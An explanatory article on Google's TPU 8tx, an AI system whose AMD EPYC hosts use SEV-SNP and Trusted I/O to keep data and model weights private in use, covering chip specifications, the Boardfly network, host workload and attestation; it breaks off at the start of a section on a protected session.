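# Google's TPU 8tx and its switch from Arm hosts to AMD EPYC processors

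## What Google announced, and the background needed to follow it

On 9 November 2026 Google announced TPU 8tx, a computing system for running AI models on data that must stay private. Its accelerators, the chips that do the heavy arithmetic, are Google's own. The general-purpose processors that send them data and instructions are EPYC server processors from AMD, an American chipmaker. Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI and infrastructure, presented the system in a post on Google's blog, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026). The post also introduced TPU 8i Max, a system Google built for models that have to process very long documents or conversations.

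In its own statement the same day, AMD called TPU 8tx the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing (Gibson, 2026, *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI*). Confidential computing protects data during processing, and the protection should hold even against the company running the machine. AMD's claim is limited to TPUs because Google and Nvidia already offer cloud customers confidential computing on graphics processors (GPUs), the more common kind of AI accelerator, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*.

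The choice of AMD was unexpected because Google has its own server processor, Axion, which it unveiled in 2024 and used in both TPU systems it launched in April 2026. Google has not directly said why it chose an outside supplier for TPU 8tx.

### TPUs, hosts and the two kinds of work

A Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is a chip that Google designs for the arithmetic of neural networks. A neural network stores what it has learned as a very large set of numbers, called weights, and produces an answer by multiplying tables of those numbers with tables that represent the input. An ordinary processor can do this, but slowly. According to Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, the core of a TPU is a unit that multiplies such tables by loading data once and passing it through thousands of small arithmetic circuits, which add up the results along the way with few trips back to memory.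 Google designed the first TPUs more than a decade ago for voice recognition and translation in its own products. It now uses TPUs to train and run its Gemini models and rents them to cloud customers, usually as a "slice" of a pod, a cluster that can hold thousands of chips.

TPUs cannot run a server by themselves, so they work with a host processor, the same kind of CPU that runs websites and databases. The host runs the operating system, receives requests from the network, prepares the data, sends it to the TPUs and starts the job. *AMD, 구글 AI 반도체에 서버용 CPU 공급…AI 인프라 협력 확대* (박, 2026), a Korean report on AMD's statement, likened the host to a conductor who keeps many chips working together. The host also matters for privacy, because a customer's request passes through its memory on the way to a TPU. A system that protected only the TPUs would leave the request readable in the host's memory.

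Most host processors belong to one of two families, x86 and Arm, which use different instructions. AMD and Intel make x86 server processors, while Axion is an Arm chip. A program compiled for one family does not run directly on the other, so changing the host also affects the software. AMD lists x86 compatibility as one of the benefits of using EPYC with TPU 8tx.

The work is of two kinds, training and inference. In training, a model processes large amounts of text or other data, and after each batch the system measures the model's error and adjusts the weights slightly. Training a large model can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the chips must constantly exchange their adjustments. In inference, the finished model answers questions with its weights fixed, typically producing one word or fragment of a word at a time. The chip has to read the weights from memory again for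 each new fragment, so it can spend more time waiting for memory than calculating. According to Google Cloud's *8th generation TPUs*, training needs computing throughput and fast links between chips, while real-time inference needs memory bandwidth (the rate at which data move between memory and chip) and very short delays. Delays matter most with AI agents, programs that plan and carry out a task over many steps, because each step has to wait for the one before it.

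### From the April launch to four systems

Google announced the first chips of its eighth TPU generation on 22 April 2026 at Google Cloud Next, its conference for cloud customers. TPU 8t was for large-scale training and TPU 8i was for inference (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2026, *What's next in Google AI infrastructure*). Vahdat wrote in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that both chips can run various workloads, but that specialising them makes them more efficient. That helps to explain how Google could use a chip meant for training in a system meant mainly for inference in November.

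The April post also emphasized that both chips ran, for the first time, on Google's own Axion host processors. Vahdat argued that owning everything from host to accelerator let Google save energy in ways that aren't possible when the two are designed independently. TPU 8tx, which Google announced less than seven months later, fits poorly with that argument because its host and accelerator come from different companies.

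The November systems reuse the April chips. TPU 8tx has the same silicon as TPU 8t, and TPU 8i Max combines two TPU 8i chips on one package, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*. This reuse lets Google deliver specialised systems "in a matter of months rather than years". Google's product page introduces the two as additional systems, and TechRadar, following the hardware site ServeTheHome, calls them configurations of existing chips. The AMD hosts also appear to be existing processors, since AMD's statement names its fifth-generation EPYC line, code-named Turin, which has been on the market since October 2024. The evidence favours this account over the one in *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* (Dotson, 2026), which described both systems as new chips and the AMD hosts as custom processors.

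Dotson is more useful on the purpose of TPU 8i Max. A model's context window is the amount of material it can use while answering. Google's Gemini supports a window of a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. The more material a model has to use, the more memory it needs close to the processor.

The table follows Tom's Hardware's comparison of 12 November. "Not stated" marks details that Google had not given by then.

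| System | Purpose | Silicon | Host | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU 8t | Large-scale training | TPU 8t | Axion (Arm) | 3D torus |
| TPU 8i | Low-latency inference | TPU 8i | Axion (Arm) | Boardfly |
| TPU 8tx | Confidential inference; small-scale training | Same as TPU 8t | Fifth-generation AMD EPYC (x86) | Boardfly |
| TPU 8i Max | Inference over very long contexts | Two TPU 8i chips on one package | Not stated | Not stated |

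The last column gives the pattern of links between chips. A 3D torus is a three-dimensional grid whose opposite edges are connected, and Boardfly is Google's layout for reducing the number of hops a message makes. TPU 8tx therefore combines the training system's chip with the inference system's network. TPU 8i Max may well keep TPU 8i's Axion hosts and Boardfly network, but that is a guess based on its chips.

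### Confidential computing

Suppose a hospital rents a machine from a cloud provider to run an AI model that summarises patient records. Encryption protects the records from anyone who lacks the key while they are stored on a disk (data at rest) and while they travel over a network to the provider (data in transit). But the machine has to decrypt the records before it can do any arithmetic on them, and while it works they are in its memory in plain form (data in use). Google says it intends TPU 8tx to deal with this exposure, according to EconoTimes' *Google Taps Fifth-Generation AMD EPYC CPUs for Its Confidential TPU 8tx System* (2026).

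While the records are in use, the hospital depends on the provider's honesty and security. An administrator with enough privileges could copy the memory, and so could an intruder who had taken over the software that manages the provider's servers. Contracts and privacy law may forbid this, and a reputable provider has good reason to prevent it, but the hospital cannot check from outside.

Confidential computing shifts part of that trust from the provider's staff and software to the processor. The hardware encrypts or isolates the customer's share of the memory, so the managing software can still start and stop the customer's work but should not be able to read that memory. The hospital must still trust the companies that designed the hardware, and trust that the design has no serious flaws.

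The same machine may also hold a second secret, the model's weights. Weights are expensive to produce, and anyone who copies them has, in effect, copied the model. If the hospital uses another company's model, that company also has reason to worry that the machine's operator, and perhaps the hospital, could copy the weights. Google intends TPU 8tx to protect both secrets, "keeping sensitive data and model weights protected and isolated even while in active use", in wording quoted by TechRadar.

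The protection is useful to a customer only if the customer can confirm that it is switched on. Attestation lets the customer check this through a signed report from the hardware, which identifies the remote machine's chip, its firmware (the low-level software built into a device) and the other software it is running. The hospital or the model's owner checks the report's signature and contents, and releases the data or the decryption keys only if both are correct.

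In TPU 8tx, the checks must cover the accelerators as well as the host. AMD says its technology works with security features in the TPU to verify each accelerator's identity and security settings before giving it direct access to protected memory.

### Intended customers and availability

Google aims TPU 8tx at regulated enterprises and governments that want to run frontier models (the most capable ones), proprietary models or autonomous agents alongside their most sensitive data. According to EconoTimes, Google told the press that requests from highly regulated customers helped drive the design. The hospital in the example would fit this description, as would a bank or a tax authority. Agents make protecting the data more pressing, because an agent working on a bank's files may open thousands of customer records in one task, while a chatbot sees only what someone chooses to type into it.

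TPU 8tx is mainly for inference, but ServerNews' *Google представила ИИ-ускорители TPU 8tx и TPU 8i Max* (2026), a Russian account of Google's post, adds that customers can also use it to fine-tune a model, which means training the model a little further on their own private data. They can also distil a large model into a smaller one, or improve an agent by reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. They can do all this without moving confidential data from one cluster to another. This is a practical advantage for a bank, which would have to secure each extra cluster and explain it to a regulator.

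Google plans to let certain customers install TPU 8tx in their own data centres, according to TechRadar, which cites Mark Lohmeyer, the head of Google Cloud's AI and computing infrastructure. Vahdat lists such sales as the most recent use of TPUs. He says TPUs have nearly 100 customers, including AI laboratories, trading firms, retailers and universities, but that figure covers the whole TPU business and doesn't indicate demand for TPU 8tx.

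The release date of TPU 8tx is unclear. On 14 November 2026 Google Cloud still marked all four eighth-generation systems "Coming soon", including TPU 8t and TPU 8i, which Google had promised to make generally available by the end of the year. The newest generally available TPU was Ironwood, from the seventh generation. Gibson reports AMD's statement that EPYC processors are "now powering" the hosts of TPU 8tx. This may well be true of machines inside Google, but it does not indicate when a hospital can rent one.

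Google had not published a price or a full specification when Tom's Hardware reviewed the announcement. It claimed that delays on TPU 8tx can be as little as half those on TPU 8t, but EconoTimes points out that Google did not give the test conditions. The two systems use the same chip, so the published figures for TPU 8t give buyers some idea of TPU 8tx's speed and memory. Without a price, they cannot tell how much the added protection costs.

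## The chip, the network and the work of the host processor

The published figures for TPU 8t come from *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, an article that two members of the Google Cloud team wrote for the April launch (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026). It lists a peak speed of 12.6 petaflops (12.6 × 10^15 arithmetic operations per second) at 4-bit precision, 216 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that the chip can read at 6,528 GB/s, and 128 MB of faster on-chip memory.

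### The chip that TPU 8tx reuses

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, but neural networks can do much of their arithmetic at this low precision, and shorter numbers are faster to move and multiply. Going from 8 bits to 4 doubles the speed of the multiplication circuits, so a model that needs 8-bit numbers would run at no more than about 6.3 petaflops on the same chip.

Most of the arithmetic happens in the TPU's matrix multiply unit, which multiplies tables of numbers. A vector processing unit does the smaller jobs between multiplications, such as rescaling results or turning scores into probabilities. Google sized the vector unit so that its work overlaps with the multiplications and doesn't hold them up. The chip also has SparseCores, which fetch small items scattered across memory. StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish* explains that Google developed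 them for recommendation systems, which look up short entries in enormous tables. Google's specification also lists an "LLM Decoder Engine". The name suggests that it helps generate text, but Gupta and Mugazambi do not describe what it does.

Their figures for the two April chips show what Google gave up by building an inference system on the training chip.

| Feature | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
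| Peak speed at 4 bits | 12.6 petaflops | 10.1 petaflops |
| HBM capacity | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 6,528 GB/s | 8,601 GB/s |
| On-chip memory | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Specialised units | SparseCore, LLM Decoder Engine | Collectives Acceleration Engine |

TPU 8t can perform about 1,930 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from HBM, and TPU 8i can perform about 1,170. Since memory usually limits the speed of text generation, more of TPU 8t's arithmetic capacity sits idle than of TPU 8i's. At Hot Chips, a conference on processor design, Google said that inference needs more HBM per unit of compute, according to ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). If each chip holds 100 GB of weights and has to read all of them for every new fragment of text, the reading alone takes about 15 milliseconds on TPU 8t and 12 on TPU 8i.

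The training chip does better at reading the prompt. A model can process all the words of a prompt together, so the chip uses each weight it fetches for thousands of words, and arithmetic limits its speed. TPU 8t's peak arithmetic rate is about 25% higher. A bank whose agents read long contracts and write short answers would lose less by using this chip than one whose agents write long reports.

These numbers may not all hold for TPU 8tx. Tom's Hardware marks its compute, memory and bandwidth as "Not stated", while the Taiwanese outlet INSIDE, which TechRadar cites, carries over TPU 8t's 12.6 petaflops and 216 GB. The compute figure is probably right, because the silicon is the same, unless Google runs it at a different clock speed. The memory figure is slightly less certain, because La Rocco, in *Google*, a German report on the announcement, lists memory among the things Google says it can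 adapt without designing a new chip, along with the enclosure, the network and the security functions. The calculations below use TPU 8t's figures.

### From the torus to Boardfly

The largest models run on many chips at once, and the chips have to exchange results as they work. TPU 8t connects its chips in a 3D torus, in which each chip has direct links to six neighbours and every row closes into a ring. A message to a distant chip travels through the chips in between, and each link it crosses is called a hop.

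Because a message can go either way round a ring, it never has to travel more than half the ring's length. In a torus with sides of a, b and c chips, the longest path is therefore

floor(a/2) + floor(b/2) + floor(c/2) hops,

where "floor" means rounding down. Gupta and Mugazambi work through a torus of 8 × 8 × 16, which has 1,024 chips. Its longest path is 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. The path grows with the machine: 9,600 chips, the size of TPU 8t's largest pod, would have a longest path of 32 hops if Google arranged them as 20 × 20 × 24.

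Boardfly, the network that TPU 8tx takes from TPU 8i, shortens the path with more long-distance links. Four chips on a board form a small ring. Copper cables join eight boards into a group of 32 chips, with a direct connection between every pair of boards. Optical switches, which steer light between fibres, join up to 36 groups, for a total of 1,152 chips. Up to 1,024 of these are active, and the rest are presumably spares. A message to a distant chip crosses its own group, takes an optical link and crosses the destination group, in at most seven hops.

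The longest path between two chips is seven hops in Boardfly, 56% less than the 16 hops in an 8 × 8 × 16 torus. The average path in that torus is only eight hops. Gupta and Mugazambi give no average for Boardfly, so the typical saving could be smaller than 56%.

The hops matter for inference because many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, which contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each fragment of text to only a few of them. This reduces the arithmetic, but the experts sit on different chips, and the choice of expert changes with every fragment. Any chip may therefore need to reach any other, and the results have to come back before the next layer of the model can start. A model with 60 such layers needs 120 trips across the network, one after another, for each new fragment. If every trip were a worst case, Boardfly would save 1,080 hops per fragment, or 1.08 million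 hops over an answer of 1,000 fragments.

In training, by contrast, most network traffic consists of chips adding up their adjustments to the weights, which they can do by passing partial sums to their neighbours around a ring. StorageReview notes that this ring traffic fits the axes of a torus almost exactly, and that Boardfly gives up some bandwidth on it to shorten delays between arbitrary chips.

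### The claim of half the latency

TechRadar reports Google's speed claim as up to 2x lower latency than TPU 8t, while La Rocco reports it as up to double the performance. These are nearly equivalent for one user waiting for one answer, but they can differ greatly for an operator, because a machine can answer each user faster without serving more users in total.

The test conditions are also missing. A buyer would need to know which model Google ran, at what precision, on how many chips, for how many simultaneous users and with how long a prompt. It would also help to know whether the delay is the wait for the first word, the gap between words or only the time that messages spend in the network, and whether the privacy protection was on during the test.

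In April, Gupta and Mugazambi claimed that Boardfly improved the latency of "communication-intensive workloads" by up to 50%. This is the same factor of two as the November claim, which may well describe a workload of that kind. If the shorter paths were the only improvement, communication time might fall in proportion to the longest path, from 16 hops to 7. For the total time to halve, communication must then have taken up about 89% of it on TPU 8t. Less congestion or better software could lower that share, but a model that spends most of its time reading weights from HBM would gain far less than a factor of two.

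Boardfly's benefit also depends heavily on the number of chips. One TPU 8t board carries four chips with a total of 864 GB of HBM, enough to hold the weights of a model with 1.5 trillion parameters at 4 bits each (750 GB). Within a single board, a torus or a ring needs at most two hops, so a customer who used only one board would see almost no benefit from Boardfly. Operators who care about speed often spread a model over more chips than it needs, so that each chip has fewer weights to read. TPU 8tx probably gains most over TPU 8t in these deployments, because Boardfly reduces the number of hops between chips.

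Google compares TPU 8tx with TPU 8t, and a comparison with TPU 8i would likely be less flattering. TPU 8i has a Collectives Acceleration Engine, which combines results from many cores and, according to Google, cuts the on-chip delay of such operations to a fifth of the previous generation's. TPU 8tx has TPU 8i's network but TPU 8t's silicon, so it should lack this engine.

### One request, from arrival to answer

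Suppose the hospital from the earlier example sends a patient's file to a model on TPU 8tx and asks for a summary. The model's weights are already in the TPUs' memory because the operator loaded them when the service started.

The encrypted request arrives at the server's network card and goes to the host processor. Software on the host decrypts it inside the protected part of memory, checks that the sender may use the model, and queues the request.

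The host then cuts the file into tokens, the words and fragments of words that the model works with, and replaces each with a number from a fixed list. A file of 7,500 words becomes about 10,000 tokens. The host also decides which requests the TPUs should process together. This is called batching, and it has a large effect on cost because the TPUs can read the weights once and use them for every request in the batch.

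Next the host sends the numbers to the TPUs over PCIe, the standard link between a processor and its accelerators, and starts the program that runs the model. The system also encrypts data on this link. At four bytes per token, the file is only 40 kilobytes.

The TPUs now do nearly all the arithmetic. They first process the whole file in one pass and store the intermediate results for each token in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. Then they produce the summary one token at a time. For each token, they read the weights and the cache, exchange results over Boardfly, and calculate a probability for every token that could come next. StorageReview lists sampling, the step that chooses one of these candidates, among the host's jobs, though it can also run on the accelerator.

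As the tokens come back, the host turns them into text, checks whether the summary is complete, encrypts it and sends it to the hospital. An agent may need further steps. For example, if the model outputs a query for last month's blood tests, ordinary software has to look them up in a database and send the result back to the model in a new, longer request. A task with 50 such steps passes through the host 50 times.

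The CPU therefore handles everything before and after the TPUs' calculation, and it must also keep the TPUs supplied with work. AMD promotes EPYC for this role in the statement Gibson reprints, as Google had promoted Axion. Gupta and Mugazambi wrote that the Arm hosts removed a bottleneck in data preparation, and ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* (2026) reported that Google had doubled the number of CPU hosts in each TPU 8i server. ServeTheHome reports that this gives one Axion for every two TPU 8i chips. Neither company published a test comparing EPYC with Axion in this role.

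In earlier generations, data from the network went to the host's memory first, and the system then copied it to the TPU. TPUDirect, a feature of TPU 8t, lets network cards and storage systems exchange data directly with the TPU's memory, without going through the host. It is unclear whether TPU 8tx keeps this feature. If it does, Google would have to protect this path separately, because it also bypasses the processor that protects the customer's memory.

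### What the PCIe link can carry

TPU 8t connects to its host through a PCIe Gen5 x16 interface, according to TechRadar, which cites ServeTheHome. "Gen5" sets the speed of each lane at 32 gigabits per second in each direction, and "x16" means 16 lanes. The link uses 130 bits to carry every 128 bits of data, so the capacity is

32 × 16 × 128/130 ÷ 8 ≈ 63 GB/s

each way. Real transfers run somewhat slower, because each packet also carries addresses and checks.

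The TPU reads its own memory (HBM) at 6,528 GB/s, about 104 times the speed of its 63 GB/s link to the host. Filling all 216 GB of HBM through the link takes about 3.4 seconds, but the chip can read it all back in 33 milliseconds. This is why operators keep the weights in HBM. If the TPU had to fetch 216 GB of weights from the host for every token, a 300-token summary would take 17 minutes.

The link hardly slows the hospital's request. Its 40 kilobytes cross in less than a microsecond, plus a small fixed delay, and even a million-token prompt takes about 63 microseconds.

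Starting a service requires loading the weights onto the chips. Each chip has its own link, so a thousand chips can load in parallel in the same 3.4 seconds as one. Shared storage may be slower than the links combined. StorageReview puts the combined speed of Google's storage service at 10 TB/s, and at that rate, filling 1,024 chips with different data would take about 22 seconds.

The link also matters when software moves a KV cache out of HBM to make room. Google announced two tools for this in November. According to La Rocco, Agent Compute Engine pauses idle agents and moves their working memory off the accelerator, while TPU Sync organises transfers between HBM, the host's memory, storage and the network. An agent waiting for a person to approve a payment doesn't need to occupy scarce HBM. But a 10 GB cache takes about 0.16 seconds to cross the link in each direction, so moving it is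 worthwhile only if the agent will be idle for much longer than that.

The AMD host should have enough memory bandwidth to keep the links full. AMD (2024) lists 12 channels of DDR5 memory for each fifth-generation EPYC, each running at up to 6,400 million transfers per second. At eight bytes per transfer, the theoretical total is 614 GB/s. The four TPUs on a TPU 8t board can together draw 252 GB/s, about 41% of that. The number of TPUs per host in TPU 8tx is not public, but with four or fewer, the links would reach their limit well before the host's memory bandwidth did.

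### When a faster host helps

A host can prepare the next step while the TPUs run the current one. As long as the host finishes first, its work adds nothing to the time between tokens. If the TPUs need 15 milliseconds for each step and the host needs 5, doubling the host's speed would leave the step at 15 milliseconds. With a small model that needs only 3 milliseconds on the TPUs, the TPUs would have to wait for the same host, and doubling its speed would cut the step from 5 milliseconds to 3.

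The host's share of the work also grows with the number of requests. StorageReview points out that tokenisation, batching and routing scale with the number of simultaneous users, not model size. A faster host, or one with more cores, is therefore most useful to a customer who runs a small model for thousands of people, or who runs agents that call databases and other programs at every step. The size of this advantage is hard to judge because AMD sells fifth-generation EPYC processors with 8 to 192 cores and did not specify which processor in its statement on TPU 8tx.

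It does little for a large model that is writing a long answer. The limits there are HBM bandwidth and the network between the TPUs, and the CPU affects neither. Nor does a faster CPU shorten the 3.4 seconds it takes to fill the HBM, because the TPU's own interface sets the speed of the link. (A newer host with a faster PCIe generation would run into the same limit.)

### Why Google recommends it for small-scale training

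Google Cloud describes TPU 8tx as "great for small-scale training", and the hardware fits that description. Fine-tuning needs the arithmetic speed that TPU 8t has. It also needs much more memory than inference, because the system has to store adjustments and running averages along with the weights. A common method uses about 16 bytes per parameter, compared with half a byte for inference at 4 bits. Fine-tuning every weight of a 100-billion-parameter model therefore takes at least 1.6 TB, or eight chips, before counting the intermediate results. Boardfly can easily connect that many chips, and the torus would have little advantage over such short distances.

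TPU 8tx's combination of a network for inference and a chip for training is particularly well suited to reinforcement learning, which involves both. The model first produces thousands of attempts at a task, which is inference, and the system then scores them and adjusts the weights, which is training. The host also has a lot of work, since scoring an attempt may require running a program that an agent has just written.

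The largest training runs need far more than 1,024 chips, the number active in a TPU 8i pod. Google has not confirmed that a TPU 8tx pod is the same size, but if it is, its active chips have a combined peak of 12.9 exaflops (an exaflop is 1,000 petaflops). A TPU 8t superpod has 9,600 chips and 121 exaflops. If every chip ran at its 4-bit peak the whole time, which no real training run achieves, a run of 10^26 operations would take 90 days on the TPU 8tx pod and less than 10 on the superpod. Google can also join more than 134,000 TPU 8t chips through a separate network called Virgo, but no published description of TPU 8tx mentions a comparable way to scale it up.

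Host delays also matter more in very large runs, because every chip has to finish a step before any can start the next, and one slow host holds up all of them. Suppose each board of four chips has one host, and each host stalls briefly in one step out of 10,000. About 21% of all steps would be delayed with 2,400 boards, about 2.5% with 256 boards, and 0.02% with the two boards of the fine-tuning example. StorageReview reports that Google relies on a feature of the Axion hosts to keep such disturbances away from the synchronised parts of training on TPU 8t. A bank that fine-tunes a model on a few boards of TPU 8tx needs this feature much less.

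## How the system keeps data private while the TPU uses it

Google promises that data and model weights on TPU 8tx stay protected and isolated in active use. AMD is more specific. According to TechRadar, AMD says that prompts, weights and intermediate data stay encrypted in the host's memory and in transit, and that the hardware isolates them while the TPU runs. (Intermediate data are the results a model works out on the way to its answer, including the KV cache.)

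Stolen encrypted data can't be read without the key. Isolation leaves data readable, but the chip blocks any request that doesn't come from the customer's own program. If a flaw in the chip or its firmware lets an attacker past the isolation, the attacker can read the data without a key.

AMD promises encryption for the host's memory and for transfers, but only isolation for the TPU. Neither company has said whether TPU 8tx encrypts its HBM, which holds the weights for as long as the service runs. Isolation alone would be defensible, since HBM shares a package with the TPU and is much harder to tap than a memory module in a socket.

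The phrase "in transit" is also ambiguous. It could mean only the PCIe link between host and TPU, and 박 describes the encryption that way, as covering data in CPU memory and information sent to the TPU. But TPUs running a large model also send intermediate results to each other. On 64 chips, these results cross Boardfly's copper cables and the optical links between two groups, where they would be readable if Google doesn't encrypt them. A customer whose model fits on one board faces less risk, because the traffic stays on that board.

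Google's own statements also vary in strength. Lohmeyer says in Gibson's report that customers need their data to stay private "even from the underlying infrastructure". He made the weaker claim to reporters that the technology lowers the risk of physical operators reaching sensitive data. That claim is more consistent with AMD's technical papers, which leave some physical attacks out of scope.

### How SEV-SNP protects the host's memory

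A cloud server usually runs several virtual machines (VMs), each working like a separate computer with its own operating system. Software called the hypervisor manages the server, creates the VMs and divides the memory among them. Traditionally, it could also read all of that memory.

AMD introduced Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) in 2016 to remove this ability. It has since added two layers, SEV-ES and SEV-SNP (AMD, 2020). AMD's statement on TPU 8tx mentions only SEV, the name of the whole family, but the hosts very probably use SEV-SNP because AMD's method for letting accelerators access protected memory requires it.

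The AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor inside the EPYC chip, manages a different encryption key for each VM. A hardware random number generator creates each key, which stays in registers that software cannot read. The memory controller, the circuit between the processor and its memory chips, encrypts the VM's private data when writing it to memory and decrypts it when reading it back. The hospital's software can therefore use its data normally, but a hypervisor that reads the same memory gets only encrypted bytes.

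The encrypted result also depends on the data's memory address. Two identical patient records at different addresses look different once encrypted, so an attacker can't find duplicates by comparing them. The number of keys limits how many protected VMs a server can run at once, but the limit is high. AMD lists 1,006 keys and 256-bit encryption for the EPYC generation before Turin.

The processor also keeps the data it is working on in small stores called registers. When a VM pauses, SEV-ES encrypts the contents of its registers before the hypervisor takes over, so the hypervisor can't read them.

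Encryption alone doesn't stop an attacker from changing memory. Suppose the hospital's software keeps a list in memory of the staff who may open patient records, and removes a doctor from it at noon. In a replay attack, someone who controls the hypervisor copies the encrypted page before noon and puts the copy back in the same place afterward. The page decrypts correctly, so the doctor has access again, even though the attacker never had the key. According to Red Hat's *Configuring RHEL on Public Cloud Platforms with AMD SEV SNP*, SEV-ES is still vulnerable to attacks on the integrity of memory.

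SEV-SNP adds the rule that when a VM reads a private page, it must get either the value it last wrote there or an error.

To enforce this, the hardware keeps a Reverse Map Table with one entry for every 4-kilobyte page of memory that VMs may use, or about 244 million entries per terabyte. Each entry names the page's owner, which is the hypervisor, one particular VM or the Secure Processor. The hardware blocks any write that doesn't come from the page's owner, so the attacker in the example can't put the morning's page back. It doesn't need to check the hypervisor's reads this way, because the hypervisor would get only encrypted bytes.

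The attacker could still change which addresses lead to a page without altering the page itself. A VM has its own memory addresses, and the hypervisor keeps the tables that map them to physical pages. A malicious hypervisor could map two of the VM's addresses to the same physical page, so that writing to one silently changes the other. It could also switch one address back and forth between two physical pages, so that the VM sometimes reads old data.

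AMD blocks the first trick by recording in each table entry the only VM address where that page may appear. On each new translation, the hardware compares the address in use with the recorded one and raises an error if they differ.

The hardware needs the VM's help to prevent the second trick. When the hypervisor assigns a page to a VM, the hardware marks the page as not yet validated. The VM cannot use the page until its operating system validates it with an instruction that only the VM can run, and only on its own memory. If the hypervisor later alters the page's entry or substitutes another page, the VM gets an error because the page it tries to use isn't validated. This works only if the operating system tracks which addresses it has validated and never validates the same address again for a different page. The mapping between VM addresses and physical pages is then one-to-one.

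Under SEV-SNP, customers have to trust AMD's chip, the Secure Processor's firmware and the software in their own VM. AMD's paper treats everything else as malicious and possibly working together, including the hypervisor, the server's start-up firmware, the device drivers and the other VMs. SEV-SNP doesn't guarantee that the VM will keep running, because the hypervisor has to be able to take back control of the machine.

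For attestation, the VM requests a report, which the Secure Processor signs. Automata's *AMD SEV-SNP*, the documentation of a company that makes attestation software, lists four main items in it:

- a launch measurement, which is a short fingerprint of the software that the VM started with, and which changes if a single bit of that software changes
- the VM's security policy, such as whether anyone may attach debugging tools to it
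- the version of the platform, so that a customer can reject firmware with known flaws
- a field that the VM fills in itself, which can tie the report to one particular conversation

A chain of certificates leads from the signature back to AMD, so a forger would need a key from a genuine AMD chip. Automata warns that the report doesn't prove the application is free of bugs. Even if the hospital is running exactly the software it expected, that software could still write patient names to a log file.

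### Why accelerators are harder to protect

All of this protects the processor and its memory. A TPU is a separate device connected over PCIe, and SEV-SNP by itself treats every such device as untrusted. The hardware therefore blocks the TPU from accessing the VM's private pages.

A VM can mark some of its pages as shared, which leaves them unencrypted and accessible to the hypervisor and devices. Software in the VM can copy data from private memory into a shared page for the device to read, and the device returns its results the same way. AMD (2023) calls this method bounce buffering and notes that it takes time and exposes all the traffic to the host's software.

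Bounce buffering is safe enough for a disk or a network card. The VM encrypts the patient's file before copying it to the shared page, and the disk stores the encrypted bytes without decrypting them. But a TPU has to multiply the unencrypted numbers, so it needs its own key and a way to decrypt the data it receives. It also has to keep the decrypted data away from the host's driver, the program that normally has full control over the device.

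The copying could put a heavy load on a machine like TPU 8tx. With direct access, the host reads each byte from memory once and sends it to the TPU. With an encrypted bounce buffer, software reads the byte from private memory, encrypts it and writes it to the shared page, and the TPU then fetches it from there. That makes three trips through memory instead of one. If four TPUs drew data at the full speed of their links, 252 GB/s in all, the memory traffic would come to 756 GB/s, though the processor's caches would absorb some of it. A fifth-generation EPYC can theoretically deliver 614 GB/s. If one core encrypts 5 GB/s, the host would also need about 50 cores for encryption to keep up with the four links.

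### Checking the device, encrypting the link and opening the memory

The general remedy is to let a VM check a device and then trust it. The PCI-SIG, the industry group behind PCIe, has standardised this procedure as the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP). A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area such as a confidential VM. AMD's version for its processors is SEV-TIO, or Trusted I/O.

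AMD's 2023 paper describes a procedure with two trusted managers, the Secure Processor on the host and a security module built into the device. They first set up an encrypted channel, which they use for control messages and for agreeing on keys.

The processor and the device use these keys to encrypt the PCIe link with a standard called IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption). Only the processor's PCIe port and the device hold the keys. A switch along the link or a probe attached to the circuit board picks up only scrambled traffic, and the two ends can detect any change to it. IDE also stops another device from posing as the trusted one.

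The device then locks its configuration, so the hypervisor can no longer change settings such as the addresses of the device's control registers. Without the lock, an attacker could alter the device right after a check, making the check useless.

While the configuration is locked, software in the VM examines three documents. A certificate chain identifies the device and its manufacturer. An attestation report from the device describes its configuration, so the software can check, for example, whether the firmware is recent enough. An interface report lists where the device's registers are in memory, so the software can verify that it is communicating with the real device.

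If everything is in order, the VM accepts the device, and the Secure Processor helps set up the device's access. A table that the hypervisor cannot write records which VM the device belongs to. Whenever the device tries to access memory, the unit that translates addresses for devices checks this record, then checks the Reverse Map Table as the processor would for the VM itself. The TPU could then read the hospital's pages directly but would still get an error if it tried to read another customer's.

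TDISP also requires the device to keep the VM's data and work separate from the controls that the host's driver uses. A GPU or TPU has many such controls, for resetting the chip, measuring its performance or finding faults, and each could be used to read the data. This separation is similar to what AMD describes as hardware isolation while the TPU runs.

Neither Google nor AMD has said publicly that TPU 8tx uses TDISP, IDE or SEV-TIO, but the evidence supports a fairly strong inference that it does. AMD describes a system that checks each accelerator's identity and security configuration and then grants it direct access to protected memory. TDISP and SEV-TIO follow the same steps in the same order, and direct access rules out an ordinary bounce buffer. AMD also lists Trusted I/O as a new feature of the EPYC 9005 series (Turin), the generation Google chose.

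The TPU's PCIe Gen5 link doesn't rule out support for TDISP. *PCI/TSM*, a set of patches from November 2025 that prepares Linux for AMD's technology, dates TDISP to version 6.0 of the PCIe standard, but Turin supports TDISP and is itself a Gen5 processor.

The software was still new, and the same patches covered only the first of four planned phases, encrypting the link. The other three were locking and accepting the device, opening protected memory to it, and checking its certificates and measurements. Google maintains its own software for its servers and may have finished these phases privately. It could also have written its own protocol for the TPU that follows the same steps but not the standard. That would matter to customers because outside experts have studied the standard but can't study a private protocol unless Google publishes it.

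TPU 8tx reuses TPU 8t's silicon, so Google can't have added security circuits to the TPU between April and November. Anything the TPU needs to prove its identity, encrypt its link and isolate a customer's work was either already in TPU 8t or is in another component on the board.

### A protected session from start to finish

Suppose the hospital uses a model that belongs to another company, the developer, and neither wants to rely on Google's assurances. AMD has described parts of such a session for TPU 8tx. The remaining steps are common practice on machines with SEV-SNP, and Google may do them differently.

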